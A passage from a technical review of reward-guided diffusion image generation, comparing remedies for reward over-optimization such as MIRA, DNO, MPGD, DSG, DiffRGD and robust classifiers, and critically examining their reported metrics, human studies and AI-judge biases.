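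$$M_1 = \Big\|\frac1m\sum_i z_i\Big\|, \qquad M_2 = \Big\|\frac1m\sum_i z_i z_i^\top - I\Big\|$$

Both values are close to zero for ordinary noise. DNO uses them to bound the probability that values this large would occur by chance, and it penalizes noise for which the bounds are low. It repeats the check on random reorderings of the noise because a pattern may show up in only some of them.

Zhai and colleagues argue that a limit on the noise is not enough, because a tiny change in noise can produce a very different image. Their method, MIRA, penalizes drift of the output distribution instead. It minimizes

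$$-r(x_0) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t \sigma_t^2\left(\|s(x_t|z_0)\|^2 - \|s(x_t|z)\|^2\right)$$

where $z_0$ is the original noise, $z$ is the optimized noise, $\sigma_t$ is the noise level, and $s$ is the model's score, the direction that makes the noisy image more likely. The second term is meant to approximate an upper limit on the KL divergence between the images that $z$ and $z_0$ produce.

Their proof that noise limits fail concerns the distance between two noise vectors. DNO's penalty does not restrict that distance, so the proof does not apply directly to the penalty. A more direct objection is that noise can pass checks of its mean and covariance and still be unusual in other ways.

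MIRA's penalty compares the lengths of the scores but ignores their directions, so it can be zero for two quite different sampling paths. Zhai and colleagues plot the same quantity to show that MIRA's drift stays near zero while DNO's grows, but a low value is expected for MIRA because it minimizes that quantity. CMMD, a separate check, was 0.063 for MIRA and 0.281 for DNO when measured against 900 images from unguided Stable Diffusion 1.5.

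### What people preferred, and at what reward

Zhai and colleagues ran three human studies:

| Base model | Guiding reward | Opponent | MIRA's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Aesthetic score | DNO | 80.30% |
| SDXL | HPSv2 | DNO | 55.75% |
| SDXL-Turbo | HPSv2 | ReNO | 63.35% |

In the first study, 100 anonymous volunteers saw the two images in random order and chose the one they would prefer to get, based on their own trade-off between faithfulness to the prompt and aesthetics. They were not asked about realism.

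The paper does not give the number of judgments behind each percentage. The two later studies used 50 prompts each. If judgments on the same prompt correlate at 0.2, using 50 prompts leaves a margin of error of about 6.2 points on the SDXL result, even with unlimited raters. MIRA's 5.75-point lead on SDXL could therefore be due to chance, but its lead on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is far too large to be.

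The larger problem with the 80.30% figure is that the two methods reached very different rewards. The average aesthetic score was 5.37 for the unguided model, 5.65 for MIRA and 9.04 for DNO, so MIRA made only about 8% of DNO's gain. The raters were comparing light optimization with extreme optimization. Stopping DNO when its average reached 5.65 might have produced equally good images, but raters never saw that comparison.

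Best-of-50 reached an aesthetic score of 6.11 in about 1.6 minutes per image, while MIRA took about five minutes to reach its lower score. But MIRA's images had a higher CLIP score (25.96, compared with 24.07 for best-of-50), which suggests that they matched their prompts better. DNO's CLIP score was 22.96.

### The GPT-4o judge

For most comparisons, Zhai and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the judge. They instructed it to choose the "image that maximizes the reward without compromising adherence to the prompt" and listed eight lower-priority conditions, including natural lighting, no overly vibrant colors or extreme sharpening, and no completely black or white images unless the prompt requires them.

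These criteria are reasonable, but they closely match DNO's known failures, so a remedy that prevents exactly those failures has an advantage under these instructions. The human volunteers received no such list.

The only matchup that both people and GPT-4o judged was MIRA against DNO, with the aesthetic score on simple animal prompts. MIRA won 80.30% of the human comparisons and 80.00% of GPT-4o's (standard error 2.22 points). The similar win rates are encouraging, but people and GPT-4o could still have disagreed on up to about 40% of the pairs.

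GPT-4o also compared several methods with unguided Stable Diffusion 1.5. With the aesthetic score as the reward, MIRA won on 27 of 45 prompts (60.00%), best-of-50 on 25 (55.55%) and DNO on 19 (42.22%). Each percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points, so none clearly differs from an even split. This test therefore does not establish that MIRA's images are better than unguided ones.

Other AI judges have shown biases that could affect such results:

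- **Order.** Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, had AI judges choose the best of several images for 300 prompts. A judge with 4 billion parameters picked the first image 49% of the time, when chance was 28%, and reordering the images changed its choice on 60% of prompts. A judge with 8 billion parameters had almost no such bias. A small judge in *VisionQ* (2026), a benchmark for comparing the outputs of computer vision methods, instead favored the last option.
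- **Ties.** In *GenArena* (2026), a judge that was allowed to call ties did so in nearly 40% of cases where people saw a clear winner. GPT-4o had no tie option in the MIRA study, which avoids this problem but forces a choice between images that may be equally good.

The effect of an order bias depends on whether the image order is fixed or random. Suppose a judge picks the first image regardless of content in 30% of comparisons and is unbiased in the rest. If one method always comes first, two equal methods would appear to split 65% to 35%. Randomizing the order removes this advantage, but the biased choices still pull every win rate toward 50%. Zhai and colleagues report randomizing the order for people but do not report doing so for GPT-4o.

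Random mistakes also pull win rates toward 50%. In *Generation Navigator* (2026), an AI reviewer agreed with people on about 70.3% of the pairs that neither called a tie. If a judge made random errors on 30% of pairs, a true win rate of 80% would appear as 62%. But some of the disagreement may come from the people. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement between human annotators of 65.7% on ImageReward's test set and 59.7% on the data behind HPSv2.

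### Matched time and toy rewards

Zhai and colleagues also compared MIRA with methods that generate several candidates and select among them, giving MIRA the same running time as each opponent. These are MIRA's win rates on the 45 animal prompts:

| Opponent | Aesthetic score | Darkness | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, 8 candidates | 37.78% | 77.78% | 80.00% |
| FK Steering, 16 candidates | 57.78% | 75.56% | 73.33% |
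| CoDe, 20 candidates | 55.56% | 73.33% | 77.78% |
| Best-of-50 | 53.33% | 80.00% | 82.22% |

The margins of error are about 14 points, so none of the aesthetic results clearly differs from an even split, although MIRA's loss to DAS comes close. The darkness and brightness results are clear wins.

Tang and colleagues chose brightness (the average pixel value) and darkness (its negative) as toy rewards because either can be made to conflict with the prompt. When DNO without its penalty maximizes brightness for "black duck", the duck turns white, and anyone can see the failure. They also picked pairs of images with almost the same reward, one made with the noise penalty and one without. The penalized images were more likely to keep the animal's requested color, so the penalty did more than slow optimization, at least in these examples.

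Toy rewards such as darkness favor methods that can produce unusual images. Best-of-50 raised darkness only from 0.087 to 0.353, because it can only select from images the base model produces, while MIRA reached 0.894. Best-of-50 raised the aesthetic score more than MIRA did. Much of MIRA's advantage on the toy rewards may therefore come from its ability to produce images that the base model rarely does.

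They also test only one kind of exploitation. A brightness reward measures brightness perfectly, so the sampler has no error to exploit. The images go wrong because the reward omits everything else the user wanted. A penalty that keeps images near the base model's output can preserve those other qualities, since the base model can already generate images that look like a black duck. Robust classifiers address a different problem, faulty gradients, which a reward for average brightness doesn't have.

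Tang and colleagues found that their noise penalty had a smaller effect with learned rewards (the aesthetic score, HPSv2 and PickScore). When the aesthetic score guided generation, though, the penalty kept the other two scores from falling. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, offer a possible reason for the smaller effect. Drift is easy to see when a reward checks only one property, such as whether text is readable, but it can occur without obvious damage under PickScore, which responds to the quality of the whole image.

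### Rating quality when rewards are similar

A better human study would compare methods at the same reward and ask about realism separately from preference. Some fine-tuning studies come close.

*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) modifies Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to limit overconfident updates more effectively. On a text-rendering task, Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard reached nearly equal rewards, 0.94 and 0.93, but ImageReward was 0.82 for Flow-GRPO and 1.06 for GRPO-Guard, the same as for the untrained model. On GenEval, the rewards were 0.94 for Flow-GRPO and 0.95 for GRPO-Guard.

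People compared 100 pairs of images per task and judged image quality, text alignment and overall quality separately. Wang and colleagues report a clear advantage for GRPO-Guard in image quality and overall quality, but do not claim one for text alignment. If the raters saw images from the same training runs, a lower reward can't explain this advantage, although it could explain MIRA's. But "image quality" covers more than realism, and with 100 pairs the margin of error is up to 10 percentage points.

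In *GDRO* (2026), people rated images from the original FLUX.1 and from several stages of Flow-GRPO training. Their ratings of general image quality fell as the reward rose. In one example, the model got a perfect text-rendering reward by making the text so large that it crowded out the rest of the picture. Ratings at several stages provide a version of the reward-against-realism curve based on human judgment.

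Shen, Li and colleagues asked about realism directly. Five annotators rated each method's images for 500 prompts on a four-level scale. All the trained methods started from FLUX.1 and used HPSv2 as the reward:

| Method | HPSv2 | ImageReward (held out) | Realism rated "excellent" | Overall rated "excellent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1, untrained | 0.289 | 1.115 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 1.195 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
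| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 1.178 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 1.218 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 1.223 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 1.118 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

ReFL, DanceGRPO and Direct-Align raised both reward scores, but their realism ratings fell. The drops were only two or three points, but they occurred with all three methods. PickScore and the aesthetic score, which were also held out, rose too, so none of the held-out rewards reflected the loss of realism.

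SRPO, the study's own method, had the opposite pattern. Its realism rating rose more than fourfold, while its HPSv2 and ImageReward scores barely changed. SRPO scores each image against both desirable and undesirable descriptions and trains on the difference, which lets it target realism.

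## Measured results for manifold projection and shell constraints

Manifold projection and shell constraints are both designed to keep guided images realistic, so neither can stop reward exploitation that produces realistic images, such as a beautiful photograph that leaves out what the user asked for.

The best-known examples are Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion (MPGD), by He and colleagues (2024), and DSG, a shell constraint by Yang and colleagues (2024). In *DiffRGD*, Liao, Peng and colleagues (2026) reimplemented both and added their own shell constraint.

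### How MPGD projects the update

Plain guidance moves the noisy image. MPGD moves the clean-image estimate instead:

1. Compute the clean-image estimate from the noisy image.
2. Find the reward gradient at that estimate, and use an autoencoder to remove the part of it that the autoencoder cannot represent.
3. Add what remains, multiplied by the guidance strength, to the estimate.
4. Work out which noise would turn the new estimate into the current noisy image, and take an ordinary sampling step with that estimate and noise.

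The second and third steps together are

$$\hat{x}_0' = \hat{x}_0 + s\,P\big(\nabla_{\hat{x}_0} r(\hat{x}_0)\big)$$

where $P$ is the projection. The autoencoder's compressed code is too short to represent every possible pattern of pixels. If a faint texture raises the reward but has no place in the code, $P$ removes it. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion already work inside an autoencoder's code. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025), which builds on MPGD, relies on that built-in autoencoder for the projection.

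He and colleagues proved that if the data manifold is a flat subspace and the update runs along it, the next noisy image stays where images at its noise level should lie. The flatness assumption leaves two problems open.

Curvature is one limit on projection. *Harpoon* (2026), a guidance method for tabular data, assumes only that the manifold matches its tangent plane within some radius. If the manifold curves like a circle of radius 10, a step of length 1 along the tangent ends 0.05 away from the circle, and a step of length 5 ends 1.18 away. The error grows roughly with the square of the step, so projection protects least under strong guidance, where exploitation is worst.

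The other problem is that a flat subspace has no edges. If it contains a normal face and a slightly more saturated one, it contains every point on the line through both, however saturated. Guidance could follow that line far beyond anything realistic without leaving the subspace.

Projection can also remove too much. *ManifoldGD* (2026) warns that strict projection onto the tangent plane risks over-smoothing.

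### MPGD against plain guidance

Most tests of MPGD involve restoring damaged pictures. The guide is a formula that compares the damaged picture with a damaged copy of the clean-image estimate. Liao and colleagues ran four such tasks on 150 face photographs, using 1,000 sampling steps. Their plain-guidance baseline was DPS, a standard method for restoration. These are the FIDs:

| Task | DPS (plain guidance) | MPGD | DSG | DiffRGD |
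|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing pixels | 42.68 | 68.24 | 36.30 | 21.88 |
| Enlarging 4 times | 80.05 | 101.50 | 74.67 | 63.94 |
| Removing Gaussian blur | 69.38 | 95.12 | 75.85 | 63.83 |
| Removing motion blur | 80.75 | 106.99 | 87.96 | 72.26 |

MPGD did worse than plain guidance on every task. It was also less accurate pixel by pixel. For missing pixels, its PSNR (closeness to the original picture, higher is better) was 27.51, compared with 30.44 for DPS.

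With 100 steps, the order on that task reversed, with MPGD reaching a PSNR of 28.13 and DPS 26.09. Liao and colleagues kept DPS at a strength of 1 for both step counts, so with a tenth as many steps it received far less guidance in total. Yang and colleagues raised DPS's strength tenfold when they used 100 steps. MPGD's strength also stayed the same, but MPGD changes the clean-image estimate, and such a change has more effect when the steps are larger. MPGD's lead may therefore come from DPS receiving too little guidance.

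Restoration results are weak evidence about reward exploitation because the guide contains no neural network to exploit. *TAG* (2025) describes MPGD as tailored to such tasks. Liao and colleagues ran one test with a learned guide, in which Stable Diffusion 1.5 had to imitate the style of a painting. On 100 pairs of styles and prompts, MPGD had a lower style distance than FreeDoM (6.02 versus 6.35) and a slightly higher CLIP score (0.186 versus 0.183). They did not measure realism, and both scores use CLIP features.

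None of these tests included plain guidance at several strengths, so they cannot establish a gain at matched reward. The closest comparison is the PickScore experiment by Goyal and colleagues described earlier, where FreeDoM beat projection on both reward and CMMD.

### The shell constraint in DSG

DSG works with samplers that add fresh noise at each step:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu_t + \sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

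Here $\mu_t$ is the center the model predicts for the step, and $\epsilon$ contains $n$ independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length of $\epsilon$ is a sum of $n$ squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean $n$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2n}$. The length is close to $\sqrt n$, with a standard deviation of about 0.71 however large $n$ is. An ordinary step therefore almost always lands very near a sphere of radius $\sqrt n\,\sigma_t$ around $\mu_t$.

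DSG looks for the point on this sphere with the highest reward, using the gradient as a straight-line approximation to the reward. The best point lies in the direction of the gradient, which gives a closed-form step:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu_t + \sqrt n\,\sigma_t\,\frac{\nabla r}{\|\nabla r\|}$$

This step contains no fresh noise at all. To restore some, Yang and colleagues blend it with an ordinary random step, using a mixing rate $g$, and then rescale the result to the sphere:

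$$d = (1-g)\,\sigma_t\,\epsilon + g\,\sqrt n\,\sigma_t\,\frac{\nabla r}{\|\nabla r\|}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \mu_t + \sqrt n\,\sigma_t\,\frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

A rate of 0 gives unguided sampling and a rate of 1 gives the full step. The recommended rates are between 0.05 and 0.2. Runs of 1,000 steps also apply guidance only on every fifth or twentieth step.

### The right length in the wrong direction

A color image of 256 × 256 pixels has $n$ = 196,608 numbers, so $\sqrt n$ is about 443. The length of the noise varies by 0.71, or about 0.16% of that. A step that is even 1% too long is clearly abnormal, and DSG prevents such steps.

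But length is only one property of the noise. Along any direction chosen in advance, ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1 (in units of $\sigma_t$), so it would almost never move the image more than 5 or 6. A full DSG step moves it 443 standard deviations along the gradient. With mixing, the shift is

$$\sqrt n\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{(1-g)^2+g^2}}$$

which is still about 49 standard deviations at a rate of 0.1. The chance that ordinary noise would go so far in that direction is below 1 in $10^{500}$.

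Plain guidance with the same shift of 49 would produce a step of length $\sqrt{n + 49^2}$, or about 446. The shell constraint removes that 0.6% excess length but does not change the shift.

The length test is weak because it accepts arrays that aren't random. For example, an array in which every number equals 1 has length exactly $\sqrt n$, so it lies on the sphere, but it would brighten the whole picture. The noise penalty in DNO would detect this array because it also checks the mean and covariance of the noise.

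A large shift does not prove that an image is damaged. Guidance toward a blue sky, for example, has to change many pixels together, and later denoising steps may pull the image back toward the manifold. Whether the shift does harm depends on its direction, which the shell constraint takes from the reward gradient.

Liao and colleagues varied DSG's mixing rate while guiding 100 faces toward given layouts of hair, skin and other regions. They measured success by mIoU, the overlap between the regions in the generated and reference faces, where 1 is perfect. The shifts in this table come from the formula above, and assume that their code used DSG's original scaling, which their printed algorithm omits:

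| Mixing rate | Shift along gradient, in standard deviations | mIoU | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 23 | 0.53 | 95.69 |
| 0.1 | 49 | 0.76 | 110.00 |
| 0.2 | 108 | 0.90 | 157.82 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 0.93 | 248.77 |

Every one of these runs kept its steps on the sphere, but FID still more than doubled. Correct length therefore does not establish realism.

The shifts are smaller in latent diffusion models because they work on fewer numbers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on 64 × 64 × 4 numbers for a 512-pixel image, so $\sqrt n$ is 128 and a mixing rate of 0.1 gives a shift of about 14.

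### What DSG gained

Yang and colleagues added DSG to existing guidance methods and reported improvements on nearly every measure. On 1,000 face photographs with about 92% of the pixels missing, adding DSG to DPS lowered FID from 21.19 to 15.77. It also lowered LPIPS, here the perceptual difference from the original photograph, from 0.212 to 0.115.

DSG's advantage was largest with few steps. These are the PSNRs for filling in missing pixels:

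| Sampling steps | DPS | DPS with DSG |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.73 | 30.95 |
| 50 | 22.74 | 30.67 |
| 20 | 12.08 | 27.53 |

For this comparison they did retune the baseline, raising DPS's strength to 10 times its original value at 100 steps and to 20 times at 50 and 20 steps. But they give results for only one strength at each step count, so the table does not show how close DPS came to its best. The rest of the 20-step evidence needs some care because DSG's three scores for enlargement are identical to its three for deblurring, which looks like a copying error.

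The improvement did not fully replicate. Yang and colleagues found that DSG lowered FID for Gaussian deblurring from 44.05 to 28.22, but in tests by Liao and colleagues it raised FID from 69.38 to 75.85 and also made motion deblurring worse. The two studies used different blurs and different numbers of photographs, so DSG's benefit may depend on such details.

The experiment most relevant to reward exploitation used ArcFace, a face-recognition network, to guide generated faces toward a particular person. Adding DSG to FreeDoM reduced the distance to the target identity from 0.545 to 0.371, and FID from 39.61 to 34.29. Liao and colleagues found the same pattern, with the distance falling from 0.557 to 0.340 and FID from 127.05 to 95.27.

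Since DSG improved both reward and realism, weaker guidance alone does not explain the result. But each study reports FreeDoM at only one guidance strength. Another strength might have improved both of its scores, so the size of any gain at matched reward is unknown. With sketch guidance, DSG matched the sketch more closely than FreeDoM but had a worse FID (107.00 versus 101.90). This could be an ordinary trade of realism for reward.

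It is also unclear how much of DSG's benefit comes from the shell. DSG divides the gradient by its length, so the scale of the reward no longer matters, and it makes the guidance strong early in sampling and weak later. Either change could help on its own. Yang and colleagues tried to isolate the constraint by rescaling ordinary DPS steps to the sphere, which let them use a step size 100 times larger without visible artifacts. But the sphere also caps the shift at $\sqrt n\,\sigma_t$, so a step size 100 times larger does not mean 100 times as much guidance. A cleaner control would give plain guidance the same normalized gradient and schedule, and omit only the final rescaling.

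Yang and colleagues acknowledge that DSG reduces diversity, because it replaces random noise with a step that the gradient determines. They say that mixing the two helps but cannot remove the problem. They also attribute some of the loss to replacing a Gaussian with a sphere, but this can hardly matter when the noise's length varies by only 0.16%. Their results include no separate measure of diversity, so the size of the loss is unknown.

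### DiffRGD: searching on the sphere

Liao and colleagues' method, DiffRGD, starts from an ordinary random step and keeps its length. Because that length is random, the radius varies slightly from step to step, as it does in unguided sampling. DiffRGD then changes the direction of the step by gradient descent on the sphere. Each round has three parts:

1. Run the diffusion model at the current point and compute the gradient of the guiding loss.
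2. Remove the part of the gradient that points toward or away from the center of the sphere.
3. Move along what remains, and rescale the result to the original radius.

Three rounds are usually enough, and the result can stay much closer to the original random direction than a full DSG step does.

The random radius is unlikely to explain much of DiffRGD's advantage, since it changes the length by only about 0.16%. The repeated gradients are a more plausible reason, but they also make DiffRGD slower. Guiding a face took 16.5 seconds on average, compared with 4.5 for DSG. Liao and colleagues did not test DSG with the same amount of time.

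Their sweep of both methods makes it possible to estimate a gain at matched reward, with mIoU as the reward. DiffRGD's four settings gave mIoUs of 0.74, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86, with FIDs of 80.73, 89.03, 93.47 and 108.33. Linear interpolation between neighboring settings gives:

| mIoU | DSG's FID | DiffRGD's FID | DiffRGD's gain over DSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 110.0 | 82.8 | 27.2 |
| 0.82 | 130.5 | 89.0 | 41.5 |
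| 0.86 | 144.2 | 108.3 | 35.8 |

The differences are large, although FID is very unreliable with 100 images. The gain is undefined above 0.86 because DiffRGD did not reach DSG's higher scores.

The sweep did not include plain guidance. In a separate test with 150 faces, FreeDoM, run at only one strength, had an mIoU of 0.622 and an FID of 156.02. DiffRGD did better on both measures, with 0.804 and 96.10. So DiffRGD has measurably outperformed another remedy, but its gain over well-tuned plain guidance is unknown.

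Liao and colleagues also checked whether DiffRGD preserves the noise distribution. They divided the squared length of the noise by $n$, which should give 1. Early in sampling, the value was very close to 1 for both DPS and DiffRGD. With 20 of the 100 steps left, it was 1.80 for DPS and 1.37 for DiffRGD. Keeping each step on its own sphere reduced the drift but did not stop it from building up. This check, too, measures only length. Few papers measure distance from the manifold, and Lee and Lee found manifold-aware metrics in only 2 of the 17 guidance papers they surveyed.

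### Manifold-Optimal Guidance: a different setting

Two projection methods from 2026 concern classifier-free guidance, the standard technique of amplifying the difference between a model's predictions with and without the prompt. These results are only indirect evidence about reward guidance because there is no reward model to exploit, though strong classifier-free guidance causes similar symptoms, such as oversaturated color. *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026) notes that MPGD does not directly address classifier-free guidance.

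Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Optimal Guidance*, treat the model's prediction without the prompt as an arrow pointing toward the manifold. Movement along that arrow, in either direction, counts as leaving the manifold. If $u$ is the arrow scaled to length 1 and $v$ is the guidance update, the corrected update is

$$v - 0.9\,(u\cdot v)\,u$$

The correction divides the part of the update along the arrow by 10 and leaves the rest unchanged. If an update has a component of 3 along the arrow and 4 across it, the components become 0.3 and 4, and its length drops from 5 to about 4, so the correction also weakens guidance. A version called Auto-MOG also sets the strength automatically at each step.

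The main comparison uses only one guidance scale per model. On SDXL that scale was 15, and Auto-MOG lowered FID from 22.29 to 21.60. A smaller experiment with 3,000 images swept the baseline:

| Guidance on SDXL | FID | HPSv2 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale 1 | 29.10 | 26.50 | 30.80 |
| Scale 3 | 27.10 | 27.90 | 32.50 |
| Scale 5 | 26.05 | 28.55 | 33.95 |
| Scale 7.5 | 25.90 | 28.70 | 34.10 |
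| Scale 10 | 26.15 | 28.50 | 33.85 |
| Scale 15 | 26.29 | 28.42 | 33.62 |
| Scale falling from 15 to 1 | 25.80 | 28.65 | 33.90 |
| Auto-MOG | 25.10 | 29.36 | 34.67 |

Auto-MOG beats every baseline setting on all three measures, so a lower scale cannot explain its advantage. Its FID lead is 1.19 points over the baseline at scale 15 but only 0.80 over the baseline at scale 7.5, so about a third of the larger lead came from the baseline's unnecessarily high scale. The exact gain at matched reward is undefined because no baseline setting reaches Auto-MOG's HPSv2 or CLIP score.

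At scale 15, the baseline's HPSv2 and CLIP scores are identical in the main comparison and the smaller experiment, but Auto-MOG's HPSv2 score is 29.00 in the first and 29.36 in the second. If the researchers carried the baseline's scores over from one experiment to the other, Auto-MOG's lead on both metrics may be smaller than the table shows.

Stronger correction sometimes made results worse. In the version without automatic strength, dividing by 50 instead of 10 lowered the CLIP score from 34.35 to 32.10 and raised FID from 25.75 to 26.50.

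People also preferred Auto-MOG to ordinary classifier-free guidance. In 2,960 comparisons by 37 people, it won 62.0% on overall quality and 60.6% on realism. The comparisons involved only 80 prompts, but even if judgments on the same prompt correlated at 0.1, the margin of error would be about 4 points, so the preference is clear. In about 15% of the comparisons that Auto-MOG lost, experts found its images "over-polished", which fits the warning about over-smoothing. A second study compared Auto-MOG with two earlier corrections at high guidance scales, which Jia and colleagues chose to make artifacts as visible as possible. Auto-MOG won by about two to one, but this doesn't show how the methods compare at lower scales.

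### CFG-MP: a gain at matched Inception Score

*Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "manifold" in another sense, to mean the set of noisy images for which the model makes the same prediction with and without the prompt. Guidance amplifies the difference between those two predictions, so the guidance scale has no effect on these images.

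The method, CFG-MP, takes an ordinary guided step and then applies a correction meant to move the image toward this set. The correction goes back half a step using the prediction without the prompt, then forward half a step using the prediction with it. CFG-MP can repeat this several times, and a variant called CFG-MP+ uses the earlier repetitions to reach the set faster.

Despite its name, the manifold projection in CFG-MP is similar to stronger guidance. If the conditional and unconditional predictions barely change over half a step, going back and forward adds half of the difference between them to the image, the same amount that raising the guidance scale by 0.5 would add. CFG-MP therefore applies more guidance than its baseline at any given scale, so comparing the two at the same scale is misleading.

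Cai and colleagues tested three scales on ImageNet, generating 50,000 images for each result. They report FID and the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. All methods in this table ran the network 60 times per image:

| Guidance scale | Baseline FID | Baseline Inception Score | CFG-MP+ FID | CFG-MP+ Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
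| 1.5 | 8.95 | 65.90 | 9.21 | 76.78 |
| 2.0 | 10.26 | 70.57 | 10.28 | 84.67 |
| 2.5 | 12.85 | 76.26 | 12.30 | 88.72 |

At the same guidance scale, the baseline and CFG-MP+ have almost the same FID. At a matched Inception Score, the FID of CFG-MP+ is about 3.6 points lower. CFG-MP+ reaches a score of 76.78 at a scale of 1.5 with an FID of 9.21, while the baseline needs a scale of 2.5 to reach 76.26, where its FID is 12.85. With 120 network runs per image, the gain is again about 3.6 points. Raising the baseline's scale therefore does not reproduce the effect of CFG-MP+.

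The Inception Score is not a reward that guided the images, so this comparison is only an analogy to gain at matched reward. The baseline was probably not at its best. Its FID was lowest at a scale of 1.5, the smallest tested, and might have been lower still at smaller scales. Lee and Lee put the FID of the same model, DiT-XL/2, at about 2, whereas the baselines here never got below 7.45, even with 120 network runs. Jia and colleagues' baseline for that model had an FID of 19.14, which Auto-MOG reduced to 8.78. Both remedies improved a model that was performing far below its known ability, and neither study shows how much they would improve it at its best settings.

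## Measured results for robust classifiers and steadier gradients

With projection and shell constraints, the reward model's gradient still determines what changes. Robust rewards and gradient smoothing instead improve the gradient itself. Nearly all the evidence comes from classifier guidance.

### How adversarial training changes the gradient

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights $\theta$ to lower its average loss $\ell$ on labeled images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

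$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)$$

The inner maximum finds the attack, which is the change $\delta$, no longer than $\varepsilon$, that most increases the classifier's loss. The outer minimum trains the classifier to give the right label $y$ despite this change. In practice, a few gradient steps produce the attacked image, the classifier trains on it, and the cycle repeats.

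When $\varepsilon$ is small, the worst-case loss is roughly $\ell(x) + \varepsilon\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|$, so adversarial training penalizes large gradients. The classifier has to stop relying on features that a small change can reverse. Suppose a bird's shape gives a feature value of +2 for one species and −2 for another, while a faint texture gives +0.2 or −0.2. A classifier trained in the ordinary way can use both. But an attack of length 0.5 can push the texture value from 0.2 to −0.3, while it can only reduce the shape value from 2 to 1.5. After adversarial training, the classifier relies on shape, and following its gradient changes the shape in a way that a person would recognize. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned.

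Kawar and colleagues also cite the proof that gradients can change without affecting the loss, but it supports their argument less than it seems to, because it adds the same function to the score of every class. That function cancels when the scores become probabilities, so it also cancels in the gradient of the log-probability, which guidance follows. A better argument is that a low loss on the training images is little evidence of how the loss behaves just next to them, which adversarial training checks.

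### A robust classifier at several guidance strengths

A guidance classifier has to classify noisy images, so Kawar and colleagues added diffusion noise to each training image before attacking it. The attacks had a maximum length of 0.5 and took up to seven steps. They stopped as soon as the classifier misclassified the image, because full attacks on very noisy images can overwhelm a classifier early in training. The baseline classifier also trained on noisy images, but without attacks.

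On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, they gave both classifiers the same architecture and ran both at several strengths. These are the FIDs:

| Guidance strength | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.67 | 7.67 |
| 0.0625 | 7.65 | 7.62 |
| 0.125 | 7.62 | 7.58 |
| 0.25 | 7.65 | 7.60 |
| 0.5 | 7.87 | 7.79 |

The robust classifier did better at every strength, but that could just be because its gradients are smaller and it guides more weakly. Comparing the best result in each column is more useful, because a comparison at one strength couldn't rule out a badly tuned baseline. The ordinary classifier's FID falls and then rises, so its best strength probably lies within the range tested, yet its FID never gets as low as the robust classifier's 7.58.

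However, every gap in the table is smaller than the random variation in FID, which is around 0.1 when each score uses 10,000 images, as here. Some of this variation would cancel if both classifiers used the same seeds. Kawar and colleagues also chose this robust classifier as the best of 15 trained with different attacks, based on FID at a strength of 0.25. At that strength, 12 of the 15 beat the ordinary classifier, two tied and one did worse. The 15 had an average FID of 7.63, compared with 7.65 for the ordinary classifier, so robustness probably helped a little, but the best result overstates the benefit.

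Guidance helped more on ImageNet. With 50,000 images and each classifier at its best guidance strength, FID was 5.91 without guidance, 2.97 with the ordinary classifier and 2.85 with the robust one. This comparison is less controlled because Kawar and colleagues trained the robust classifier themselves but downloaded the ordinary one.

The strongest evidence is in a sweep of precision and recall on ImageNet, which allows a comparison at matched precision. The ordinary classifier's recall in this table comes from strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Two of the robust classifier's values, at precisions of 0.80 and 0.84, are interpolated:

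| Precision | Recall, ordinary classifier | Recall, robust classifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

The two classifiers are almost equal under weak guidance, but under strong guidance the robust one keeps noticeably more variety for the same precision, and weaker guidance can't explain the difference. Reward damping showed the same pattern in the Gaussian example, where it mattered only at high rewards. But precision isn't the guiding reward, and Kawar and colleagues do not report how often the images showed the requested class.

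In a survey, participants compared 200 pairs of images, each pair made from the same class and seed, and judged which image was "more realistic, and more aligned to the description". Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favored the robust classifier, 32.4% favored the ordinary one, and the rest were "same". Excluding "same" answers, the majority preferred the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. With 200 pairs, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

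The survey, though, compared the two methods at strengths where the robust classifier had higher precision (0.82, compared with about 0.77) and lower recall. People who see one pair at a time can notice better individual images but not a loss of variety across the set. The ordinary classifier might have won some of those votes at a higher strength.

### Refining finished images

A simpler test removes the diffusion model from the loop. Ganz and Elad (2021), in *BIGRoC*, took finished images and moved each one a limited distance along a classifier's gradient, toward its intended class. No later denoising step could clean up a bad gradient. They refined 50,000 ImageNet images from a guided diffusion model using three classifiers:

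| Classifier used for refinement | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 2.97 |
| Trained on clean images | 3.19 |
| Trained on noisy images (the one that guided the images) | 2.77 |
| Adversarially trained | 2.53 |

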